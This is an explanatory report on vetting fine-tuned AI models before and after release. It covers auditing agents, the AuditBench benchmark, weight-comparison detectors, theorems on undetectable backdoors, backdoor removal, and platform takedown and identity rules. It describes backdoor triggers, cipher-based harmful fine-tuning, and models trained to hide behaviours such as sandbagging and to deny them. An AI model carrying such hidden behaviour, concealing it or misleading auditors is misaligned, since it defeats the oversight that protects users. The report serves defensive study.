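The documented checks screen the data and test the model separately. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, tried using the two together. They built an auditing agent, an AI system that investigates a fine-tuned model and its training data and gives a risk score from 0 to 10. It ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and had six tools:

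- reading individual training examples
- getting a summary of the whole dataset from another model
- sending the same prompt to the base model and the fine-tuned model
- running a standard benchmark of 330 harmful prompts
- running that benchmark in a form adapted to whatever the agent suspects
- writing and running Python code

The agent could use these tools in any order and as often as it liked. A typical audit took about 20 steps.

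Egler and colleagues tested it on 13 models they had fine-tuned from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service. Eight were adversarial and reproduced published attacks, and their harmful training sets had all passed OpenAI's data screening. Several of these models misbehaved only in particular circumstances, such as when a prompt contained a trigger phrase, and looked fairly safe on the standard benchmark.

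The other five were benign. Their training data consisted of two general instruction datasets (Alpaca and HelpSteer), questions about proteins and disease, text in Kashmiri, and examples of insecure code written for teaching.

The team ran over 1,400 audits. For each set of tools, the agent audited every model 20 times, which gave 160 audits of adversarial models and 100 of benign ones. The table shows the share of adversarial audits that scored above a threshold set so that 1% or 5% of benign audits also exceeded it.

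| Tools available to the agent | Detected at 1% false alarms | Detected at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts to both models | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Standard benchmark | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data and prompts | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Data, prompts and standard benchmark | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Data, prompts and dataset summary | 43.7% | 51.1% |
| Data, prompts and adapted benchmark | 47.7% | 57.6% |
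| Data, prompts, adapted benchmark and summary | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| The same four tools plus Python | 56.2% | 60.1% |

With all its tools, the agent detected 56.2% of the adversarial audits at a 1% false alarm rate. Egler and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could still often evade it. The agent identified each of the eight attacks at least once, and it had the most trouble with one whose data gave almost no hint of its purpose.

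The agent did very poorly when it could only send prompts, because it didn't know what to look for. With access to the training data, it could find things to test. If many examples contain the same odd phrase, the agent can add that phrase to a harmful request and see whether the answer changes. The summary tool also helped, because it covered the whole dataset. It led the agent to an attack in which only 1% of the examples were harmful, which the agent could easily have missed by reading a few lines at a time.

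Comparing the fine-tuned model with its base model helps to identify the cause of a behaviour, as it did with custom GPTs. If only the fine-tuned model complies when the odd phrase is present, the training almost certainly introduced the behaviour. However, the agent's prompting tool always returned answers from both models, so the experiment couldn't measure how much the comparison helped.

The 1% false alarm rate is also uncertain. It represents one of 100 benign audits, so the true rate could be as high as about 5% even if the audits were independent, which they weren't because they covered only five models. One or two high scores on benign models can greatly change the results, which probably explains why adding the summary to the adapted benchmark cut detection from 47.7% to 4.2% at one threshold and slightly raised it at the other. The researchers also chose the thresholds on the same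 audits they used to measure performance, so a provider that fixed a threshold in advance might do worse.

### Trouble with benign models

Some of the agent's false alarms had good reasons. The model trained on Kashmiri text occasionally answered harmful requests, though not very coherently. The agent gave the protein model high scores because it considered the training data false medical information. It also found places where ordinary training had slightly weakened a model's safeguards, and found more of them with better tools. Egler and colleagues point out that a strong enough auditor can get harmful answers out of a benign model.

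Part of the difficulty is that the researchers labeled a model benign if nobody had meant to make it harmful, while the agent was told to assess the risk the model posed. A hospital that accidentally weakens a model's safeguards has done nothing dishonest, but the provider may still want to repair the model before patients use it. Providers could ask an auditor to judge separately how dangerous a model is and whether the customer seems to have meant to make it dangerous. They could use the first judgment to decide whether to release the model and the second to decide whether to investigate the account.

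Repeating the audit reduced the false alarms. The researchers had ten agents audit each model, then gave the reports to another agent, which could read the full transcripts and investigate further before giving the final score. With access only to the data and both models, this arrangement detected 49.4% of the adversarial cases with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single agent.

A single audit with the same access cost about $1 and took several minutes, while the average fine-tuning job cost $120. Ten audits and a final review would cost more than $10, roughly a tenth of the price of training. That seems affordable for a model a company plans to offer to the public, though perhaps not for every trial run.

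The agent's performance depends on the model it runs on. With access to the data and both models, Claude Sonnet 4 detected 20.3% of the adversarial cases at a 1% false alarm rate, and OpenAI's o3 detected 16.6%. Qwen 2.5 72B raised fewer false alarms but failed to bring out the harmful behaviour. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones might do better. The researchers chose Sonnet 4 over the larger Opus 4 because Opus's safeguards made it refuse to examine some of the material, a problem that could also affect newer models.

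An auditing agent also has to read data that an attacker may have written to mislead it, as does the AI judge that reviews agent skills on ClawHub. Egler and colleagues tried to distract the agent and failed, but they expect that a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

### Auditing without the training data

A repository of downloadable models often has the weights but not the training data. Later experiments test what an auditor can find without that data. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) created 56 models based on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours.

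An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An attempt counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary conversation alone and 58.0% with the best additional tool. This tool used a second AI model to write many varied text openings, which the audited model then continued outside the usual chat format.

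Tools that read or alter the model's internal activity did less well. They are based on the idea that a model may represent a subject internally even when it avoids mentioning it. In one set of 16 attempts, a tool that translates internal activity into recognizable topics pointed to AI regulation, and the agent identified the model's bias against regulation eight times instead of once. But with each of two tools that only varied the prompts, the agent succeeded 15 times on the same model. Adjusting internal activity to make models more honest reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%, because the models often confessed to faults they didn't have.

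The agent's success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged across tools, its success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest group, the agent did worse with nine of the 12 extra tools than with conversation alone. A person hiding something in a model can choose the training method, so a marketplace should pay most attention to the results for the hardest group.

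These percentages aren't comparable with the 56.2% in the earlier experiment. Every AuditBench model had something to find, and the agent had that information, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often an auditor would wrongly flag a model with nothing to find.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of a base model to have known behaviours, then trained one small add-on that makes each copy describe its own behaviour when asked. An auditor can attach the same add-on to any new model made from that base. This suits a provider with a few base models and many customers, since the provider has to train only one add-on per base model.

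On AuditBench, an agent with this tool succeeded in 59% of its attempts. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best method, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their best tool, so the real advantage may be very small.

The add-on also did fairly well against fine-tuning attacks. The team tested it on nine models that complied with harmful requests only when the requests were disguised. Software turned the add-on's answers into five guesses for each model, and at least one was right 57.8% of the time. The add-on identified the problem at least once in seven of the nine models. The method did not use the models' training data, so a provider could use it to double-check a model whose data look clean.

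However, the reports can be false. In one test, the add-on reported sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) in 33.0% of answers from two models that were doing it and 15.8% of answers from models that weren't. A single report would be a reason to investigate, but it wouldn't justify blocking a model.

### Comparing weights and internal activity with the base model

Other methods measure what fine-tuning has changed inside the model, without talking to it. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) subtracted the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and found that the main directions of change correspond to newly learned behaviours. When they applied this method to commercial models, they could tell that the makers had trained some to solve mathematical problems, use emoji or write prompts for an image generator.

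*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) compares the two models' internal activity as they process the same prompts. The test models were trained on harmless data mixed with a small share of harmful medical advice. The method separated contaminated models from clean ones almost perfectly when only 1% of the examples were harmful, whereas a method based on the models' answers found nothing until the share reached 7.5%. Parekh's summary reports this result for four kinds of model, but the main tests used only one, with half a billion parameters. One of the four fell short of near-perfect separation even when 5% of the examples were harmful.

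*Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) retested both approaches on larger models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each method was scored on how reliably it ranked harmful models above harmless ones, where 1 means always and 0.5 is no better than chance. CANARY scored between 0.66 and 0.73 in four kinds of test, and an adapted version of the weight-comparison method scored between 0.57 and 0.66.

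Bao and colleagues' own method, TRACE, scored between 0.91 and 1.00. For each base model, they train reference models on three kinds of data: compliance with harmful requests, refusals of such requests, and ordinary tasks. They record how each kind of training changes the weights, then compare an unknown model's weight changes with these to find the closest match. With only four to eight reference models of each kind, the results were close to those from the full set.

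The score rose steadily with the share of harmful examples in the training data. To check that TRACE wasn't just responding to dangerous subjects, the team trained pairs of models on identical prompts. One model in each pair was trained on answers that complied with the harmful prompts, and the other on refusals. TRACE distinguished the two groups almost perfectly, with a score of 0.99.

CANARY's drop from near-perfect results to about 0.7 is a good reason to be careful with TRACE's figures, which so far come only from its inventors. The comparison with PEFTGuard, a rival method, also looks odd. PEFTGuard scored 0.15 on the paired models, which means it consistently ranked them the wrong way round. It probably didn't suit the test or needed more adaptation, and the same could be true to some extent of the other rivals.

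TRACE also tests for only one kind of harm, so a model with a secret political loyalty might not resemble any of TRACE's references. Comparing new browser extensions with ones Google has already removed has the same limitation. It finds repeats with little effort but is poor at finding anything new.

*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) is designed for auditors who have neither the weights nor the training data. It uses the probabilities that the base and fine-tuned models assign to possible next words to look for a task on which someone has slanted the model's answers. The method requires a list of tasks to try, and the researchers assume that the affected task is on it. A marketplace that tests only the tasks in a model's description couldn't rely on that assumption.

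### What the extra evidence can't settle

Training data are harder to interpret than an app's code, because they don't show everything the model learned from them. Fraser and colleagues cite an experiment in which training a model to write insecure code also made it misbehave on unrelated subjects. An auditor who read that dataset might test the model only for insecure code.

The evidence may also be incomplete when a customer has fine-tuned a model in several rounds. If the auditor compares the final model only with the previous version, any harmful behaviour from the first round will appear in both and look normal. The provider should compare the final model with the one it originally supplied and examine the data from every round.

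Confidentiality also limits review. Training files can contain a company's private records, and customers may object to even a software auditor reading them. Microsoft runs its evaluations in private workspaces in the customer's region and doesn't keep training data as part of them. An auditing agent could work under the same conditions, but it would have to quote some of the data to justify a high score, so the provider would need rules on who may read its reports.

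To use the methods that compare weights on a downloadable model, a repository needs to know which base model it was fine-tuned from. The repository could require uploaders to name the base model before publication and then verify their answer, since a fine-tuned model's weights usually stay close to those of its base. It could then compare the two models without asking for any training data.

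## What a passed test proves

The auditing agent that Egler and colleagues built detected 56.2% of adversarial cases at a 1% false alarm rate. A provider that ran it on every submission would also want to know what share of flagged models are adversarial, and what share of passed models are. Both depend on how common adversarial submissions are, which the experiment couldn't measure.

### How many flags are right

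Suppose a provider receives 100,000 submissions. The table shows what the agent would do if 1% of them were adversarial and if 0.1% were.

| | 1% adversarial | 0.1% adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial models caught | 562 | 56 |
| Adversarial models missed | 438 | 44 |
| Acceptable models wrongly flagged | 990 | 999 |
| Share of flags that are right | 36% | 5% |
| Share of passed models that are adversarial | 0.44% | 0.04% |

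A pass is fairly weak evidence here. It lowers the chance that a model is adversarial from 1% to 0.44%, which cuts the risk by a little more than half.

With p for prevalence, m for the miss rate and f for the false alarm rate, as before, the share of flags that are right is

p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f].

When bad submissions are rare, most flags are false alarms, and reducing those helps more than catching more bad submissions. If 0.1% of submitted models were adversarial, a detector that caught every one would raise the share of correct flags only from 5% to 9%. Keeping the 56.2% detection rate and cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 36%. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, concluded that the false alarm rate is also the limiting factor for software that watches computer systems for break-ins.

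Automatic rejection would therefore be a bad policy. At 1% prevalence it would turn away 990 honest customers to stop 562 dishonest ones, and at 0.1% it would turn away about 18 honest customers for each dishonest one. But ignoring the flags would make the detector useless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* makes this point about the same dilemma in computer security.

The flags are more useful when people follow up on them. At 1% prevalence, people would have to examine 1,552 models instead of 100,000. At two hours each, that is about a year and a half of one person's work. If they confirmed 90% of the adversarial models and wrongly upheld 5% of the false alarms, they would block 506 adversarial models and about 50 acceptable ones. They would not examine the 438 adversarial models that the agent missed.

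Rates measured on 13 models may not carry over to a real service. Such a small test can't rule out a false alarm rate of 5%, and at that rate only 10% of flags would be right if 1% of models were adversarial. When Egler and colleagues set the threshold high enough that no benign audit exceeded it, the same agent with the same tools caught just 6.2% of the adversarial cases. But they had chosen some of the benign models to be difficult, so ordinary customers' models might cause fewer false alarms.

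The 56.2% is also an average over eight attacks, and real attackers would favour the ones the agent is worst at detecting. The agent did worst on a model trained on number sequences that a misaligned model had produced, though few customers would have a suitable misaligned model to start from.

### What a clean result rules out

Suppose a model breaks the rules on a share v of requests. The chance that n independent test prompts produce no violation is (1 − v)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of v at which that chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − v)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

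v = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients.

The standard benchmark in the auditing experiment has 330 prompts. A model that passes all of them could still break the rules on up to 0.9% of requests. If it received a million requests a day that resembled the test prompts, it could produce anywhere from zero to about 9,000 violations a day. To lower that upper limit to one violation a day, the model would have to pass three million prompts without a failure.

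However, all 330 prompts in that benchmark ask for something harmful, unlike most real requests. If one real request in 1,000 were harmful, the upper limit would be about nine violations a day. But the number could be higher, because people who want harmful answers reword their requests when a model refuses. The prompts also cover 11 categories, with an average of 30 each, so the upper limit on the violation rate for any single category is about 10%.

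The same reasoning applies to tests of detectors. *Localize-and-Detect* trained 72 poisoned models by updating all their weights, and the attack worked well in 16. Its method identified the affected task in 15 of those and raised no false alarms on 18 clean models. That is a good result, but zero false alarms in 18 is compatible with a true rate of up to 15%. In the example above, a 15% rate would wrongly flag nearly 15,000 acceptable models.

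A provider can learn more from the same prompts by measuring how likely each one is to produce a violation, instead of recording a single answer. A model that refuses a request almost every time might still comply once in 10,000 tries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured these probabilities in several of Anthropic's Claude models and used the ten riskiest prompts in a small test to predict the risk of the worst prompt in a much larger set.

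One study used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86% of its forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Such forecasts can help decide whether a problem is likely to appear after release, but a factor of ten is a wide margin, and about a third of the forecasts for the worst prompt were too low. The method also assumes that test prompts and real requests come from the same distribution.

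### Harm tied to a rare input

That assumption fails if someone has tied harmful behaviour to an input that testers are unlikely to try, much as the SlopAds apps committed fraud only for users who had clicked an advertisement. If a share q of test prompts would set off the behaviour, the number of random tests needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q) ≈ 3/q.

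A tester needs about three million prompts for a 95% chance of hitting an input that makes up one in a million test prompts. Secret phrases are much rarer. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026), Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues used triggers of three unusual words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu". A tester who added three random words from a list of 50,000 to each prompt would have a 1 in 125 trillion chance per prompt of hitting a particular trigger. Reaching a 95% chance would take about 375 trillion prompts, or roughly 12,000 years at a thousand prompts a second.

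A trigger that is rare in testing can still be used often afterwards, because whoever planted it can type it at will or sell it to others.

A reviewer who has the training data can do much better than guess. In the auditing experiment, one adversarial model gave harmful answers only to requests written in a cipher. The agent worked out the cipher from three training examples, used it to ask how to make a bomb, and got a harmful reply.

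### Limits that better detectors can't remove

Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that a perfect detector of harmful programs is impossible. Fred Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, defined a virus as a program that infects other programs, and imagined a detector that was always right. An attacker could then write a program that runs the detector on itself and infects other programs only if the result is "not a virus". Either result would be wrong, so no such detector can exist. A review by Selcuk, Orhan and Batur lists detecting trigger-based behaviour among the problems with the same limit.

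The proof rules out only a detector that is right about every possible program. Evans (2017) notes in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that this doesn't make detection hopeless. Cohen himself pointed out that someone can build a detector for any particular virus, although someone else can always write a virus that evades that detector. He suggested accepting some false alarms and some misses to catch most viruses, which is roughly what antivirus software does.

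Strictly speaking, Cohen's result applies to agent skills that contain code but not to a language model on its own. If prompts and answers have a maximum length, a tester could in principle try every prompt. The obstacle is time, which is the subject of a later theorem about machine learning models.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagined a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a particular kind of input sets off. Anyone with the secret key can get a loan approved by changing a few details of the application. The researchers proved two results about whether the bank could find out:

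- If the bank can only send the model inputs and see its decisions, the company can plant a backdoor in any such model. Without the key, no efficient test will find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist.
- If the bank also has the weights and the training data, the company can still plant an undetectable backdoor in certain simple kinds of model, including some networks with one hidden layer. The proofs assume that certain well-studied mathematical problems are too hard to solve efficiently.

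A test is "efficient" here if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The assumptions are standard in cryptography but unproven. If they hold, no future scanner could certify every model from an untrusted trainer as free of backdoors.

The theorem covers models that sort inputs into categories, and its stronger half covers only simple ones. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) extended the idea to networks with many layers, but only if the first layer consists of fixed random numbers and the other layers meet further conditions. They also note that one of the 2022 backdoors gives its owner less power than an outsider could get without the key. Other researchers have extended the theorem to language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues describe that method as far from practical.

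### Who could plant such a backdoor

The 2022 proofs that cover the case where the bank has the weights assume that the trainer controls the random numbers used in training. A customer of a hosted fine-tuning service normally doesn't, because the provider runs the training.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can plant a backdoor only through the answers attached to training examples. It shows that if the model can learn from those examples which inputs should set off the behaviour, so can a defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples.

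Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the trigger depended on one secret position in a list of numbers, the attacked models learned the rule with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender recovered it with 85–93% accuracy. When the trigger depended on a secret combination of all the positions, neither the models nor the defender did better than chance on new inputs.

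This result offers only limited reassurance about hosted models. The defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, which an unsuspecting reviewer won't have. The result also doesn't cover attackers who craft the training inputs themselves around a secret key, although Kaneko knows of no attack that has gained cryptographic protection this way.

Someone who uploads a downloadable model controls the data, the random numbers and the final weights, so Kaneko's result gives a repository no such protection. The repository would have to trust the uploader or retrain the model.

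### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A provider may be able to remove a backdoor that it can't detect. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

One defense is to avoid asking the model the question that an attacker may have prepared for. Suppose a program for adding numbers is usually right but may have been rigged to get 20 + 30 wrong. A user can ask it for 20 + 7 and 30 − 7, then have it add the two results, 27 and 23. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

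Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that related methods work for some prediction tasks, but only when the correct answers follow certain mathematical patterns, such as lying close to a straight line. The right reply to a request for a condolence letter follows no such pattern, so these proofs don't cover chatbots.

Methods for removing backdoors from language models have experimental support but no guarantee. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) planted a second backdoor with a trigger they knew, then trained the model to ignore that trigger. This also substantially weakened the unknown backdoor, apparently because the two backdoors changed the model's internal activity in similar ways. The defender has to know what the attacker wanted the model to do, such as answer harmful requests. The main tests used 99 prompts, so even if the attack failed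 on every prompt, its true success rate could still be up to 3%.

Bouger and colleagues found that removing one backdoor from a model can also suppress others, but not all of them. They planted backdoors with eight different effects in six language models and removed them one at a time. In one version of Meta's Llama, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed one that switched it to French, but removing one that made the model write "MY NAME IS BOB" barely affected the French one. Training on clean text alone didn't weaken the backdoors.

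A provider that used such a method could not confirm that it had worked, because it would still have to test for an unknown trigger. Some backdoors may also be built to survive removal. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed that backdoors based on digital signatures can persist through further training. Removal is still worth considering for models that many people will use, if it preserves the behaviour the customer intended.

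The impossibility theorems describe the worst case, in which a submitter has the skill to build the hardest backdoor to detect. They don't establish how many real submitters have that skill, or would use it when something simpler works. Much of the abuse that researchers have found in stores was crude, such as the near-copies uploaded in bulk to ClawHub and the Chrome Web Store, though their counts would not include backdoors that nobody can detect. An imperfect check can stop many of the crude submissions.

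## Monitoring, takedown and legal duties after approval

Every check lets some harmful models through, so an operator also needs ways to find and stop them after release. How much the operator can do depends mainly on where the model runs. A provider that hosts a model handles every request and can switch the model off for everyone. A repository that offers a downloadable model can remove its page, but it can't disable the copies people already have.

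### What a host can learn from live use

Once a model is live, its host receives the prompts that people send. Whoever planted a secret trigger phrase has to send it to the model to benefit from it, and the host then has both the phrase and the harmful answer. If the model gets a million requests a day and one in a million triggers the harmful behaviour, the host receives one example a day on average, without having to guess the phrase.

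Recognizing that example is harder. Monitoring software that wrongly flags one acceptable conversation in 1,000 would produce about 1,000 false alarms a day alongside the one real case. Sorting the flags by account helps, because an account with 40 flags deserves attention before 40 accounts with one each. Monitoring also requires software, and sometimes people, to read private conversations, which a hospital or law firm may not accept.

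A host can also re-test a customized model after each edit or change of base model, even if nobody submits the change for review, as when OpenAI moves a GPT to a newer one. It could save the prompts from the original review, run them again, and compare the answers. These tests would miss changes on an outside server that the model calls, unless the host also runs them on a schedule.

### OpenAI's warnings and blocks

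OpenAI says it uses software to sort requests to GPT-5 and later models by risk. If an organization repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the organization loses access to GPT-5.

OpenAI recommends that its customers attach a safety identifier to each request, a code that stands for one end user without giving a name. If one of a tutoring company's 10,000 students kept asking about nerve agents, OpenAI could then act against that student instead of the whole company. As a mild first step, it holds back the answer while it runs further checks, and sends nothing if the request fails them. When it is highly confident of a violation, it blocks the identifier from its models.

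OpenAI admits several limits. The identifiers are optional. A blocked user can open a new account with the tutoring company, and OpenAI leaves it to the company to prevent that. OpenAI can't currently unblock an identifier, so it has no direct way to correct a mistaken block. It also says the restrictions currently concern suspicious activity in biology and chemistry, so a chatbot that helps people commit fraud may never trigger them.

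The scheme also depends on builders being honest. A builder who wants to hide what users are doing can invent a new identifier for every request, and OpenAI can then penalize only the whole organization.

There is a bigger gap for fine-tuned models. OpenAI describes this process for GPT-5 onwards, but most of the fine-tuned models its customers still run are versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. It may monitor those in other ways, but its guide mentions only safety checks. OpenAI gives no figures for warnings, blocks or mistakes, so outsiders can't judge how well any of this works.

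### Deleted models and surviving copies

Civitai's ban on models of real people shows how little a takedown can achieve once people have the files. The site blamed the ban on new legislation and payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. It then deleted at least 50,000 models, according to a count that University of Zurich researchers Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic shared with 404 Media.

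Civitai had announced a short grace period before the deletions. Users organized on Discord to save the models, and some shared software that copied them to Hugging Face in batches. In July 2025, 404 Media found more than 5,000 of the models on Hugging Face. The copies had names such as "Test model", so searching the site for a celebrity's name would not find them. The archivists ran a separate website where anyone could enter a model's old name, link or file fingerprint to get a link to the copy.

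The 5,000 copies are about a tenth of the models that Civitai deleted. This is a minimum, because nobody can count the copies on people's own computers. The ban still helped, since casual visitors to Civitai could no longer stumble on these models. But Transformer easily found the archived models, and anyone who had heard of the index could do the same.

Civitai had a fingerprint for every model it hosted. If it had shared the fingerprints of the models it deleted, Hugging Face could have blocked exact copies as people uploaded them. People who move thousands of files with a batch tool may not bother to alter each one to avoid a match.

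Unlike model repositories, phone makers can disable or remove software that users have already installed. Android's Play Protect scanner did this with NoVoice. Google reports that Play Protect also blocked 266 million attempts to install risky apps from outside the store in 2025. Users can't turn Play Protect off during a phone call, because scammers talk their victims into doing so. Operators don't always disable installed copies of the apps they remove from their stores. Some removed "nudify" apps, for example, kept working on test phones.

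No equivalent scanner monitors model files on people's own computers. The closest thing is a requirement in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the Standardization Administration of China's national standard for generative AI. A provider whose model runs on users' devices must include a security module that checks the model's output against keyword lists, keeps logs, and receives updates when the device is online. A phone maker could do this for its own assistant, but someone who downloads only the weights can run them without the module.

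Publishing a downloadable model is therefore close to irreversible. A host can reasonably approve a doubtful model and watch it closely, but a repository that does the same can't undo the release if approval was a mistake.

### Identity checks, test periods and staged release

Stores also try to make it harder for a banned developer to come back. Google has required developers on Google Play to verify their identity since 2023. Verification doesn't reliably show who controls an account, because accounts are for sale. Kaspersky's *Cybercriminals use Darknet to sell malicious Google Play apps* (2023) reports on offers from nine darknet forums, where sellers asked up to $20,000 for malicious apps and developer accounts.

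A developer's past record often doesn't help either. *Demystifying Removed Apps in iOS App Store* (2021) traced more than a million apps removed from Apple's store to 420,955 developers. Of these developers, 55% had released only one app, so Apple had no earlier apps to judge them by. Some may have been existing developers using new accounts, which an identity check could reveal. Others had probably done nothing wrong, since Apple also removes apps that are merely outdated.

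Google also makes new developers wait. Anyone who has opened a personal developer account since 13 November 2023 must have a group of testers use an app for 14 days before publishing it. Google (2023) originally justified this as a way to improve quality, saying that apps whose developers used its testing tools had three times the installs and engagement of other apps. Testing may not have caused that difference, because careful developers are more likely both to test their apps and to succeed anyway. Google now also credits testing requirements with keeping bad actors out, but it gives no figures for their effect.

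The rule initially required 20 testers, but Google cut the number to 12 after small developers complained, according to Android Authority. Even 12 can be hard to find, and AppSwap's *Google Play Closed Testing Requirements* advertises an exchange in which developers test each other's apps and can get enough testers in a few days. People who join such an exchange want credit for their own apps and have little reason to look for anything suspicious. An app built to steal contacts can pass if it does nothing malicious for two weeks. The rule may still slow down someone who needs dozens of accounts, because each new account takes at least two weeks. But buying an account opened before November 2023 would avoid the wait, which probably makes old accounts more valuable to criminals.

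Staged release limits how many people a bad version can reach before someone notices. Apple and Google let developers send an update to a small share of users first, mainly to catch bugs. The developer decides whether to do this, so it does not protect users from dishonest developers.

An AI platform could itself limit how quickly a new model gains users. If it capped each new model at 1,000 daily users for the first month, a harmful model discovered after 20 days would have had at most 20,000 user-days. Without the cap, a model that attracted 500,000 daily users from the start would have had 10 million. The cap is useful only if the platform examines what the model does during that month, and a patient builder can wait for it to end, as the publisher of Clean Master waited for years.

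### Android's identity check beyond Google Play

Google extended developer verification beyond its own store in the first four countries on 30 September, according to Keverenge (2026) in *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Android developer verification will reach every install source* that the worldwide rollout starts in January 2027 with seven distributors, including Google Play and Samsung's Galaxy Store. Over several months it will expand to every source, including apps downloaded from websites.

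In *A new layer of security for certified Android devices*, Google vice president Frey (2025) compared the rule to an airport ID check, which is separate from bag screening. Google confirms who the developer is but doesn't review the app. The rule is meant to slow down people who return with another harmful app after Google has removed the first.

To install an unregistered app on Android, users must find a setting in the phone's developer options, confirm that nobody is pressuring them, restart the phone and wait 24 hours (Simons, 2026, *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January*). The delay makes sense as a defence against scammers who keep a victim on the phone until the app is installed.

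There is little evidence so far that the rule works. Frey says Google found over 50 times more malware from apps downloaded from the internet than from apps on Google Play. This suggests the internet is a more dangerous source, but not that identity checks make the difference, since Google Play also reviews the apps themselves. Frey also says Google has seen how helpful verification is on Google Play, but gives no before-and-after comparison. Google has been banning fewer developer accounts, which would fit that claim but could have other explanations.

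Google also says that registered apps now account for over 99% of Android installs. This figure measures developers' compliance, and it means the rule will inconvenience few users. But it would also include apps from scammers who registered under a false or borrowed identity.

The gradual rollout lets Google measure the rule's effect properly. Play Protect scans phones everywhere, so Google could compare the change in malware installs per phone in the first four countries with the change in similar countries where the rule doesn't yet apply. The comparison would be most informative once the rule covers apps from websites in some countries but not others, because Frey's figure is about those apps.

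About 40 organizations signed an open letter against Google's program in February 2026. Nextcloud (2026), a maker of open-source software, published the letter in full and says that developers outside Google Play will have to pay Google a fee, accept its terms, show government identification and list all their apps.

Privacy is the most serious concern for some developers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, gives the example of a developer whose app helps dissidents avoid government surveillance. In some countries that developer could face prosecution, and the government could search a database of developers' identities to find them. EFF also asks why Google needs to see a driver's licence to decide whether an app is safe. Google would answer that the check isn't meant to decide that. In that case, its whole benefit comes from keeping banned developers out,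 which is hard when people can buy accounts.

The letter also argues that fees and paperwork fall hardest on volunteers and small teams, and that some developers can't register at all because of sanctions. Google has partly answered these objections with a free account for students and hobbyists that requires no government ID. Pogorelec reports that such an account can share an app with up to 50 devices (previously 20). That limit is enough for a class project but too low for the dissidents EFF mentions.

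The signatories' third objection is that central registration would give Google the power to disable any app across all of Android, including apps from competing stores. The European Pirate Party (2026) argues that the program is incompatible with the EU's Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest platforms treat competitors. This is a political party's interpretation of the law, not a court ruling. The signatories also say that Android's existing protections are sufficient. Google's 266 million blocked installs show that those protections stop a lot, but also that the threat is large.

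An AI company that hosts models could copy the 50-device idea by letting unverified builders share a model with a small number of people. That limit would not hold for a repository of downloadable models, because the first person to download the weights could pass them on to anyone.

### European rules on removals

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates how companies that host other people's content handle complaints and removals. Article 16 requires hosts to let anyone report a specific item as illegal, and to decide on each report in a timely and non-arbitrary way. A host that ignores a clear and well-founded report can lose its protection from liability. Article 17 requires the host to give an uploader specific reasons when it removes or restricts an item, including whether software made the decision. Articles 20 and 21 let the uploader complain to the platform free of charge for at least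 six months and take the dispute to an independent body, whose decision isn't binding.

These duties probably apply to a fine-tuned model uploaded to a public repository and to a configured chatbot in a public store, because the platform stores and distributes what a user supplied. They fit less well when a company runs a fine-tuned model privately behind its own website. The act also doesn't define what is illegal. Transformer pointed out in its report on Hugging Face that the US and the UK had banned sharing sexual images of people without their consent, but neither had explicitly banned distributing the tools that make them. If a European country's law had the same gap, a host might have no legal duty to remove such a tool after someone reported it.

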